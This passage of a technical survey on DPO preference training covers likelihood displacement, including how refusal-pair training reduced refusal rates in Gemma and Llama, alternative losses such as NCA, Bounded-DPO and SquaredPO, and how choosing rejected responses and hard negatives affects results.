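Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and had each model write two responses to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench. Another model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs should have taught the models to refuse more often.

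The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops, since nothing in the training encouraged helpfulness.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" over "Never" in that both responses refuse, so training to separate them can make the model less likely to refuse at all. Pairs with two harmful responses had the same effect. When Razin and colleagues trained on either type of pair alone, refusal rates dropped about as much as they had with the full data.

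Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen responses also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates by less. The filter still worked when it kept up to 15 percent of the pairs, so it discards at least 85 percent of the data. Preference pairs with human labels and responses from a wide range of models did not cause displacement in the first place. This suggests that the source of the pairs caused the displacement, rather than the aim of training a model to refuse.

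### Where the probability goes

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2024) give a different account, which starts from how a step on one example changes the predictions for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, states their decomposition for the first token of a response:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x',x)\, \mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

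Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the token scores on the training example. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change on prompt $x$ carries over to prompt $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Training on one prompt therefore affects another only to the extent that the network treats them as similar.

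Pushing down an already unlikely token causes what Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. A gradient step against a token lowers its score but raises every other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and the rejected response contains the last token. After a step of size 1, they become 0.89, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The two middle tokens lose probability even though no training signal was directed at them, and the most likely token gains what the other three lose.

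In DPO, the upward push on the chosen response cancels this side effect over any opening words the two responses share. After they diverge, DPO pushes down the rejected response's tokens without a matching upward push at the same position. Over many examples, this concentrates the policy's probability on whatever was already most likely, which may not be the chosen response.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to easy negatives, which are rejected responses that the model already tells apart from the chosen ones. DPO gives these pairs less weight, but the reduction is often too small to suppress the downward push on the rejected response. We should expect this early in training, when every pair has a weight of about 1/2, no matter how unlikely its rejected response already is.

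So displacement can follow both from pairs that are too similar and from pairs that are too easy. In the first account, the responses that gain are those that point in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, while in the second they are those that were most likely to begin with. Razin and colleagues consider it difficult in general to predict which responses gain when responses are long. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to a reinforcement learning method and derives a score for finding harmful tokens before an update, treating hidden embeddings as freely adjustable, as Razin and colleagues do.

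More recent experiments confirm the shift. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1 percent of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily under DPO, so other responses must have gained. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6 percent lost more in each of the next three.

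### What a binary loss adds

The binary form of NCE judges one response at a time, so it also fixes the constant that the ranking form cancels. In return, Ma and Collins's consistency proof for the binary form requires that some setting of the weights satisfies

$$p(y \mid x) = \exp(s_\theta(x,y) - \gamma),$$

with one constant $\gamma$ for all prompts. This adds a constraint for every prompt, and a model with few parameters may be unable to meet them all.

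The ranking form does not need this condition. Given a set of candidates, the true probability that a particular one is the real one is its ratio of data probability to noise probability, divided by the sum of these ratios over the set. The loss is a cross-entropy between these true probabilities and the model's, so it is lowest when they agree for every set of candidates that can occur. If the noise distribution gives every response nonzero probability, this agreement fixes the relative probabilities of all responses, and requiring them to sum to one fixes their absolute values.

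A policy is already normalized, so with a beta of 1 and the reference model as the noise distribution, the policy's log-probability serves as the score and $\gamma$ is zero for every prompt. The extra condition for the binary form then holds automatically, provided that the policy can represent the target distribution. The ranking form doesn't need the binary form's extra information if comparisons cover all responses. If they cover only two, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 is one equation with a vast number of unknowns, so an absolute target for each compared response becomes valuable.

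Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, built such a loss, called NCA. For a preference pair it is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l),$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. At a beta of 1, this is Lv and colleagues' MIO loss. If a share $\eta$ of annotators prefers a response to its competitor, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives $e^{\hat r} = 2\eta$ for that response.

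In the opening example, 10 out of 11 annotators prefer the chosen response. NCA multiplies its probability by 20/11 and the rejected one's by 2/11, which gives 0.36 for the chosen response, 0.018 for the rejected one and 0.62 for all the others combined. The odds are again 20 to 1 and the DPO loss is again 0.095, but now the minimum of the NCA loss fixes the total probability of the other responses. The two factors average 1, which assumes that the compared pair is representative of everything the reference model produces. If the other responses are much better or worse than this pair, the total will be wrong. NCA also does not determine how the total is divided among them.

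With a beta below 1, the extra condition can be impossible to meet. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and 80 percent of annotators prefer the first. The targets for $e^{\hat r}$ are then 1.6 and 0.4. At a beta of 1, multiplying them by 0.5 gives policy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a beta of 1/2, the targets must be squared first, which gives 1.28 and 0.08. These sum to 1.36, so no policy can meet both targets. Chen and colleagues' optimality theorem doesn't cover this conflict because it treats the learned reward as an unconstrained function. DPO avoids the conflict because its loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards.

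NCA raised the probability of chosen responses in training, and it helped most with reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on UltraInteract, a set of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, and tested them on eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks. The smaller model averaged 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. Most of that last gain came from two sets of simple word problems. The larger model averaged 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA.

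The advantage disappeared on general instructions. When trained with two UltraFeedback responses per prompt, NCA scored slightly lower than its ranking counterpart on two chat benchmarks. Chen and colleagues recommend NCA when good answers are rare but present in the data. They think DPO may be the better choice when the data show only which of two imperfect answers people preferred.

### Other ways to restore the constraint

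The most common remedy adds the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, times a weight $\alpha$, to the DPO loss. This selects one policy from the many with equal DPO loss. The DPO term does not depend on the total probability of the compared pair, but the likelihood term improves whenever that total grows. For any positive $\alpha$, the minimum therefore gives uncompared responses zero probability. In the opening example, their probability would fall from 0.70 to zero. In practice, only limited training and the network's generalization prevent this.

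Cho and colleagues point out that the added likelihood term easily dominates the DPO term. DPO's push on the chosen response has a strength of at most $\beta$ and fades during training, while the likelihood term's push stays at $\alpha$. With the common values $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term is at least ten times as strong. In their small Qwen experiment, it drove the probability of chosen responses toward 100 percent and moved the policy far from the reference model. They calculate that with a much smaller $\alpha$, the method has the same weakness as plain DPO.

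Their own loss, Bounded-DPO, limits what the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture,

$$\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x),$$

which cannot fall to zero. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, the chosen response keeps at least a share $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability. With $\lambda = 1/2$, this rules out the policy that gives the chosen response 0.02, because its probability could not fall below 0.10. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.3 with Bounded-DPO, 73.5 with DPO plus the likelihood term and 72.7 with DPO alone. Each figure comes from one run. For a single pair with one label, however, the minimum of this loss also puts all the probability on the chosen response.

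Yuzhong Hong and colleagues' energy-based preference model (2024) addresses the lack of coverage more directly. It replaces the choice between two responses with a distribution over all possible responses, which makes the maximum likelihood estimate unique. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so their loss compares each chosen response with the rejected one and with many weak negatives, which are responses to other prompts in the same batch. They report better benchmark results than with DPO. However, the extra negatives add computation, and responses to unrelated prompts do little to constrain plausible but wrong responses to the current prompt.

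DPO derives its loss from an objective with a KL divergence penalty, to which each response contributes its reference probability times $t\log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of its policy probability to its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss follows from an objective that applies this penalty only to the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the policy can move probability to any other response without a penalty. And since $t\log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$ rather than at $t = 1$, the penalty itself pulls compared responses below their reference probabilities.

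If some uncompared response has at least as high a reward as the compared ones, the optimum of this objective gives each compared response at most 37 percent of its reference probability. In the opening example, if the best uncompared response is as good as the chosen one, the optimum assigns probability 0.074 to the chosen response, 0.0037 to the rejected one and 0.923 to all others. The DPO loss is again 0.095. Severe displacement is therefore compatible with the DPO loss, though this result doesn't show that training will produce it.

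Other penalties, known as f-divergences, replace $t\log t$ with another function $f(t)$, and the implicit reward becomes $\beta f'(t)$. Pipano and colleagues show that resistance to displacement requires $f$ to have its minimum at 1 or above. They choose $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is not convex, and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. Its implicit reward is $\beta(\log t)/t$, so beta is in effect ten times as large for a response that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability.

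In Pipano and colleagues' experiment on Reddit summaries, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Only 4.2 percent of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first epoch under SquaredPO kept losing probability in every later epoch. DPO's win rate against the untrained model dropped from 51.8 percent after one epoch to 34.7 percent after four, while SquaredPO's stayed near 51 percent. DPO scored slightly higher on standard chat benchmarks after one epoch, though the researchers had not tuned the settings for SquaredPO.

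The condition on $f$ is necessary, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient. SquaredPO still depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, so a given gap is compatible with many pairs of probabilities. Its loss also gets worse if a chosen response's probability rises beyond about 2.7 times its reference value, because $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$. That is a small increase for a long response, whose probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

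### When displacement is harmless

Training should produce displacement when neither of the compared responses is very good. In the first table, moving nearly all the probability to other responses is optimal if they are sufficiently better than the chosen one. DPO can sometimes find such responses without any data on them.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose scores are linear in two features. The features are (1, 0) for the first response, (1/2, 1/2) for the second and (0, 1) for the third, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare only the second with the third. With unlimited labels and a beta of 1, DPO learns a score gap of 1 between them. Because the scores are linear, the first response must also score 1 higher than the second. The policy's probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09,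 which is the RLHF optimum. The best response, which never appeared in the data, has doubled its probability, while both the chosen and rejected responses have lost probability.

But the labels and the policy would have been the same even if the first response had been terrible. Displacement is safe here because the true rewards follow the same linear pattern as the network's scores.

An open-ended question may have thousands of good answers, and the exact wording of the chosen one rarely matters. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement may often be harmless there. Displacement is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable, as in a mathematical derivation, or when the most likely alternative is the opposite of what the developer wants, as with refusals. The log-probability of the chosen responses does not show which case applies,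 so a developer has to sample responses from the trained policy and judge them, as Razin and colleagues did when they counted refusals.

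## Which rejected responses teach the model most?

A developer often has several worse responses to a prompt and must pick one to pair with the chosen response. A model trained with NCE learns little from negatives that are easy to recognize, so in theory the best pick seems to be a hard negative, which is a rejected response that the current policy scores nearly as high as the chosen one, or higher. Some experiments support this. In others, the hardest pairs make the model worse, or the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than anything about the rejected ones.

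### What the gradient weight favors

DPO's gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_l$ and $\hat r_w$ are the implicit rewards of the rejected and the chosen response. If the chosen response's implicit reward is 4 higher, the pair is easy and its weight is 0.018. If the two rewards are equal, the weight is 0.5. If the rejected response's implicit reward is 4 higher, the policy ranks the pair wrongly and the weight is 0.982, about 55 times that of the easy pair.

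This weighting is slow to separate hard pairs from easy ones. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and with a beta of 0.1, training has to raise the odds of the chosen over the rejected response about 150-fold before the weight falls to 0.38. Which pairs go into the dataset therefore matters more than the extra weight the loss gives to hard ones.

The weight also multiplies the difference between two gradients, one for each response. If the responses are nearly identical, their gradients largely cancel, so even a pair with a high weight may change the model only slightly.

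### Noise that is too easy to recognize

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) uses the term "density chasm" for a gap between two distributions so wide that a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while estimating their ratio badly. In its simplest example, the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millionth, and the noise follows one with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, the estimated ratio is far off, even though the classifier can represent the true ratio exactly with its single adjustable parameter and a grid search rules out the optimizer as the cause. An exponential increase in samples reduces the error only linearly.

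In their experiments, the problem generally appears when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). This threshold is rough, since the divergence in the simple example is only 13 nats. Text can quickly reach such values, because two language models that differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token differ by 30 nats over a 300-token response.

To fix this, Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets between data and noise. They estimate the density ratio between each dataset and the next, which are harder for a classifier to tell apart than data and noise, and multiply the ratios.

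Too few samples can cause the problem, but *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows that it persists even with unlimited data. The paper's example uses two bell curves of the same width, one for the data and one for the noise, with means a distance $R$ apart. When the model equals the noise, the loss is log 2, the same as DPO's starting loss. At the correct answer, the loss is about $e^{-R^2/8}$, within a factor of two. For $R = 10$ that is roughly four millionths, and the curvature of the loss around the answer is almost as small. Many wrong means therefore give nearly the same loss as the right one, and gradient descent with the usual step sizes needs exponentially many steps to get close. Gutmann and colleagues illustrate the same flattening in ten dimensions with bell curves of different widths.

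Liu and colleagues prove that rescaling every gradient to length 1 solves the problem for the two bell curves. They also replace the logarithmic loss with an exponential one to extend the guarantee to a wider class of distributions. Rescaling would help less with a mixed batch of preference pairs, because the easy pairs would still contribute the smallest share of each step.

### The best noise is not a copy of the data

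If easy noise teaches little, the best noise might seem to be noise that nobody can tell from the data. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, show that this is wrong. They fix the total number of samples, data and noise together, and look for the noise distribution that gives the smallest error in large samples. When the noise is already close to the data, or when nearly all the samples are noise, the answer is

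$$p_n(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(x)\,\big\lVert I^{-1} g(x)\big\rVert,$$

where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $x$ with respect to the model's parameters, and $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $g\,g^{\top}$ over the data. The noise should therefore fall where a small change in the parameters would change the probabilities most.

Suppose the unknown parameter is the variance of a bell curve. At one standard deviation from the mean, a slight change in the variance doesn't change the density, so samples there carry no information about the variance. The optimal noise has little density around those two points and is concentrated near the center and in the tails. If the noise has to be a bell curve too, its variance should be 3.84 times that of the data. If the mean is unknown instead, the best bell curve for the noise is shifted to one side of the data,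 in either direction.

The gain is useful but modest. For estimates of the mean when nearly all samples are noise, Chehab and colleagues' formulas imply that switching from noise that has the same distribution as the data to the optimal noise removes 36 percent of the error that comes from using noise. They also find that an equal split between data and noise is generally not the best.

Their analysis covers binary NCE with a correctly specified, normalized model, so it does not apply directly to DPO. But a small calculation for judged pairs gives a similar answer. Suppose a response's reward is an unknown number $\theta$ times the amount of some quality it has, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. A pair whose responses differ by $d$ in that quality then provides

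$$d^2\,\sigma(\theta d)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta d)\big)$$

units of Fisher information about $\theta$. This is zero for identical responses and close to zero when annotators always agree. It is highest when $\theta d$ is about 2.4, at which point annotators prefer the better response 92 percent of the time. The most informative pair is one with a clear winner that some annotators still get wrong.

### Negatives decide what the model learns

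The early work of Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, shows how much depends on the way in which negatives differ from the data. They wanted a model to learn parts of speech from unlabeled sentences, with the help of a dictionary that lists the possible tags of each word. For every observed sentence $x$ they defined a neighborhood $N(x)$, which contains the sentence and altered versions of it, and trained the model to maximize

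$$\frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in N(x)} p(x')},$$

where the probability of a sentence is a sum over all the ways to tag it. The table gives the share of ambiguous words that the model tagged correctly after training on 96,000 words. Guessing at random gives 35 percent.

| Negatives | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Any sentence of the same length | 78.9 |
| One word deleted or two neighbors swapped | 75.2 |
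| Two neighboring words swapped | 74.7 |
| None chosen (expectation-maximization, the standard method) | 60.9 |
| One word deleted | 59.9 |
| Any run of words deleted | 57.3 |

Deletion does badly because it often leaves a good sentence, such as "The dog sleeps" from "The old dog sleeps". A model can learn which words tend to stay without learning anything about adjectives. The largest deletion neighborhood did worst, so a closer approximation to the full normalizing constant cannot explain the differences between neighborhoods.

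Same-length sentences worked much less well as negatives when the dictionary was incomplete. Smith and Eisner removed rare words from it, so that the model had to consider every tag for them, and gave the model the words' spelling as a clue. With the best smoothing setting, accuracy over all words fell from 91.9 to 73.6 percent for same-length negatives, but only from 90.9 to 89.5 percent for swaps. A model can distinguish the observed sentence from arbitrary sentences of the same length by its choice of words. A swapped sentence contains exactly the same words, so the model has to account for their order, and it needs the parts of speech to do that.

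The same reasoning applies to preference pairs. Whatever two responses share cannot explain why one won. If both have the same length and layout but the rejected one has a mistake in its third step, the mistake is the main difference the model can learn from. If the rejected response is also much shorter, the model can learn to prefer longer responses without learning to avoid the mistake.

### Choosing hard negatives with MC-PO

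Preference researchers borrowed the idea of hard negatives from search engines and image recognition. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) ranks negatives from easiest to hardest: an unrelated response, a response to a similar prompt, a wrong answer sampled at high temperature (with much randomness), and a wrong answer sampled at low temperature. The last is the hardest because it is close to the model's most likely response. *HPS* (2025) uses all the rejected responses to a prompt and penalizes the harder ones more.

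Chen and colleagues, who showed that DPO is ranking NCE with one negative, derive a rule for choosing it. The exact likelihood gradient contains an average over samples from the energy-based model, so the responses that this model considers probable contribute most. Their algorithm, MC-PO, favors such responses:

1. Take a prompt with one chosen response and several rejected candidates.
2. Compute each candidate's implicit reward $\hat r$ under the current policy.
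3. Draw one candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$.
4. Take a DPO step on the chosen response and the drawn candidate.
5. Repeat with the updated policy.

If three candidates have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the algorithm draws them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the draw is uniform at first and becomes selective as training proceeds. The published version also includes the chosen response in the draw. When it is drawn, both responses in the pair are the same and the step has no effect.

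When this draw contains only the chosen response and one rejected response, it picks the rejected one with probability $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which is also the pair's weight in DPO's gradient. Weighting a pair and sampling it are therefore two ways to give hard negatives the same emphasis, and MC-PO does both.

Doing both changes what the loss estimates. Suppose many candidates come from a distribution $\mu$, independently of the chosen response. The drawn negatives then follow a distribution proportional to $\mu\, e^{\hat r}$. With that as the rejected source in the density-ratio formula, training settles where

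$$\hat r = \log\frac{\pi_w}{\mu} - \hat r + \text{constant},$$

so the implicit reward is half of $\log(\pi_w/\mu)$, plus a constant. Ordinary DPO with random candidates would learn the whole of it. Hard-negative sampling therefore acts like a doubled beta and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Some of MC-PO's benefit might come from this caution, and a comparison with DPO at twice the beta would help to find out.

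Chen and colleagues trained two models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses from different language models for each prompt. They always used the top response as the chosen one, discarded the second to reduce noise in the pairs, and kept the other five as candidates for the rejected response. They trained a third model on its own responses, which a larger Llama had ranked. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark judged by a language model.

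| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MC-PO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MC-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 25.1 | 30.9 | 42.0 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | 33.7 | 35.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 66.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |

The largest gains are also the least certain, because DPO's Arena-Hard results for Mistral had a standard deviation of 12 points across the three runs. For the model that trained on its own responses, the candidates were similar, so there was less to gain from choosing among them.

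Further tests suggest that how the rejected response is selected matters. Always taking the candidate with the lowest implicit reward gave poor and erratic results, while always taking the highest did about as well as sampling when all five candidates were available. Using three sampled negatives per step instead of one raised the Llama SFT model's AlpacaEval score from 35.8 to 37.4, while using three random negatives raised it only from 33.7 to 34.4. Pairing the chosen response with every candidate took four times as long to train and reached 34.2. MC-PO adds about 30 percent to DPO's training time.

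Hard negatives also worked well in mathematics. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) built an automatic checker that scores a solution for missing steps, contradictions, wrong formulas and other faults. In one example, the task is to find the change from a $20 bill after buying four $3 notebooks at a 10 percent discount. The rejected solution correctly calculates the price as $10.80 but then subtracts $12 from $20. From about 600,000 solutions, they kept about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution was moderately wrong and discarded pairs in which it was completely wrong.

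They compared these pairs with random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using three models with 1.5 billion parameters each. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one of the models scored 65.2 percent before DPO, 64.1 after training on random pairs and 67.1 after training on the selected pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its scores were 76.3, 77.1 and 80.1. The other two models showed the same pattern.

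But besides finding hard negatives, the checker gave some pairs more weight than others and removed misleading ones, such as those whose "correct" solution reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Lu and colleagues blame such pairs for the losses on MATH. The experiment therefore supports selecting pairs carefully, but it doesn't separate the effect of harder negatives from that of cleaner labels.

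### Experiments on the quality of both responses

Pan and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Tülu 3's developers had already fine-tuned on good answers, and trained it on prompts from two public datasets, 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model ranked five responses to each prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

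| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen response moved the score by up to 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one by at most 2.9. Better rejected responses, presumably harder negatives, made the result slightly worse.

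In the lower rows of the table, the chosen response gets worse and the gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrinks at the same time. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment on UltraFeedback. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only 0.8 to 1.4. They also cite Khaki and colleagues (2024), who got similar results whether they paired the best of several responses with the worst or with a random one.

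These results do not directly contradict Chen and colleagues', because Pan and colleagues graded rejected responses with an outside reward model, whereas MC-PO uses the policy's own implicit reward, which changes during training. A rejected response can score well with the outside reward model and still be easy for the policy to tell from the chosen one, for instance because another model wrote it in a different style.

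### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues found that pairs of weak responses can improve a strong model. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the chosen responses set the limit, which implies that such pairs should be useless. Geng and colleagues' explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that the difference in quality within a pair can improve a model even when imitating the chosen response would make it worse. In a pilot study, they removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5.

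To measure how large the difference between chosen and rejected responses should be, they paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated samples of the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose as the difference in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Chosen responses helped less when they came from a model much weaker than the trained one, but those from stronger models added little over those from a model about as good as the trained one.

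Training made the model worse in two cases, when the chosen response came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one came from either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. All three Qwen models are much stronger than the model being trained. Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of both responses fall, which is the displacement seen in other experiments, and they suspect that training was suppressing good behavior present in both responses.

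They also prove that learning from weak teachers is possible in a simple setting. The student and both teachers are linear classifiers, each described by a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its direction is to the true one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

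where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. The better teacher points more nearly in the true direction, so this difference has a positive component along it, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, errors in random directions are almost perpendicular to the student's own, so a moderate amount of training does more good than harm, though too much would fit the errors as well. For a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

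The weak point of the analogy is its assumption that the directions are random. Language models learn from much the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and the errors that the teachers share with the student are the most likely to do damage.

### Does the density ratio reconcile these findings?

For pairs from two separate sources, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss depends on the chosen and rejected sources only through their ratio. How this affects quality is easiest to see for a small move away from the reference model. If $q(y)$ is the quality of a response, then to first order

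$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q] \;\approx\; \frac1\beta\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\Big(q,\; \log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}\Big).$$

The covariance is taken over responses that the reference model would write. Training helps if the better responses among them are relatively more typical of the chosen source than of the rejected one. This condition doesn't require the chosen source to be better than the reference model, so delta learning fits the formula well. The failures with the 72-billion-parameter model also fit, at least loosely, because the differences between two very strong models may have little to do with the differences between a weaker model's good and bad answers.

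However, the formula treats the chosen and rejected sources symmetrically, while Pan and colleagues' results are far from symmetric. The theory of judged pairs explains those results better, because a reward model had ordered the responses. With such labels, the source of the compared responses doesn't affect the population estimate as long as the comparisons link all the responses of interest. On this account, the quality of the chosen responses matters because it determines which responses the data cover. Each of their datasets with the best response as the chosen one contains information about the best responses, whatever they are paired with. A dataset that compares only low with worst responses contains none, so the network has to extrapolate.

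The results also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on Geng and colleagues' three small-model datasets averaged between 59.3 and 63.4 over 11 benchmarks, but their AlpacaEval scores ranged from 15.8 to 36.1. Pan and colleagues' main comparison uses AlpacaEval, while their GSM8K scores on UltraFeedback stayed between 78.6 and 80.8. So the conclusion that the quality of chosen responses matters most may hold for chat benchmarks but be much weaker for arithmetic. The theory is compatible with both sets of results but would not have predicted either.

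### Rejected responses that are actually good

A rejected response can score high because the policy overrates it or because the pair is mislabeled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) sorted pairs by validation loss and found that DPO worked better without the difficult pairs, those with high loss, for all four models and both datasets tested. Training on the difficult pairs last did not bring the same benefit as leaving them out. The difficult pairs did more harm in a version of UltraFeedback with known labeling errors than in a cleaner dataset.

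A rough calculation shows why labeling errors are concentrated among hard pairs. Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and the policy independently ranks 90 percent of the pairs correctly. The policy then disagrees with the label on 18 percent of the pairs, and the label is wrong in half of those. If the policy improves to 95 percent, the label is wrong in about two thirds of the disagreements. As the model improves, a larger share of the pairs chosen by hard-negative selection is therefore mislabeled, and DPO's gradient gives each of these mislabeled pairs a weight above 1/2.

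In NCE, a good response among the noise samples is not an error. If the data and the noise produce it equally often, the upward and downward pushes on it balance, and the estimated density ratio is correct. But the pushes balance only over many samples. In a preference dataset with one pair per prompt, a good response on the rejected side usually has no counterpart on the chosen side to balance it.

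Removing every doubtful pair can discard much of the data. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), about half of the pairs in two common datasets have ratings less than one point apart. The paper proposes keeping these pairs but using only supervised fine-tuning on them, and DPO only on the easy ones. A wrong label then does less damage, because the chosen response in a close pair is probably decent anyway and training no longer pushes the rejected one down.

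### Near-identical pairs

Hard negatives can also be too similar to the chosen response. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each rejected response was a copy of the chosen one with two random tokens swapped. DPO on these pairs badly damaged the Llama SFT model, which then won only 1.1 percent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval and 3.2 percent on Arena-Hard. When the swapped copy was only one of several candidates, picking the rejected response at random gave win rates of 23.6 and 50.5 percent, and picking it with MC-PO gave 29.0 and 58.1. Chen and colleagues attribute MC-PO's advantage to its use of the policy's own probabilities, which steers it toward negatives that are close in meaning instead of near copies. MC-PO still scored almost 7 points lower on AlpacaEval than it did without the swapped copies.

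Smith and Eisner's objective, like DPO's, doesn't constrain the total probability of the compared texts. Swaps still worked well for them because a tagger only labels existing sentences and never uses that total. But a policy has to generate text, so its output changes if probability shifts from the chosen response and its near copies to other text.

### Building a preference dataset

The evidence is strongest for improving the chosen responses first, until they are at least about as good as what the policy already writes. For chat, improving them further can still help. A developer who has only weak models can use a larger model's responses as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, but the two should differ clearly in quality. A difference of about half a point was enough on Geng and colleagues' 5-point scale.

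A plausible rejected response with an identifiable mistake is a better choice than an absurd one or a near copy of the chosen response. It should match the chosen response in length and format, so that the mistake distinguishes the two. If each prompt has several rejected candidates and the labels are reliable, sampling the candidates according to their implicit reward is worth trying.

Extra annotation is most useful where the policy and the label disagree. In the example with 10 percent wrong labels, these pairs make up 18 percent of the dataset, and only half of their labels are right. Suppose a second annotator, who is also right 90 percent of the time and makes independent errors, labels each of these pairs again. Where the two annotators agree, their label is right 90 percent of the time. A second language model from the same family would be a poor choice of annotator because it is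 likely to repeat the first judge's mistakes.

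## How much comparison data is needed, and where are the errors largest?

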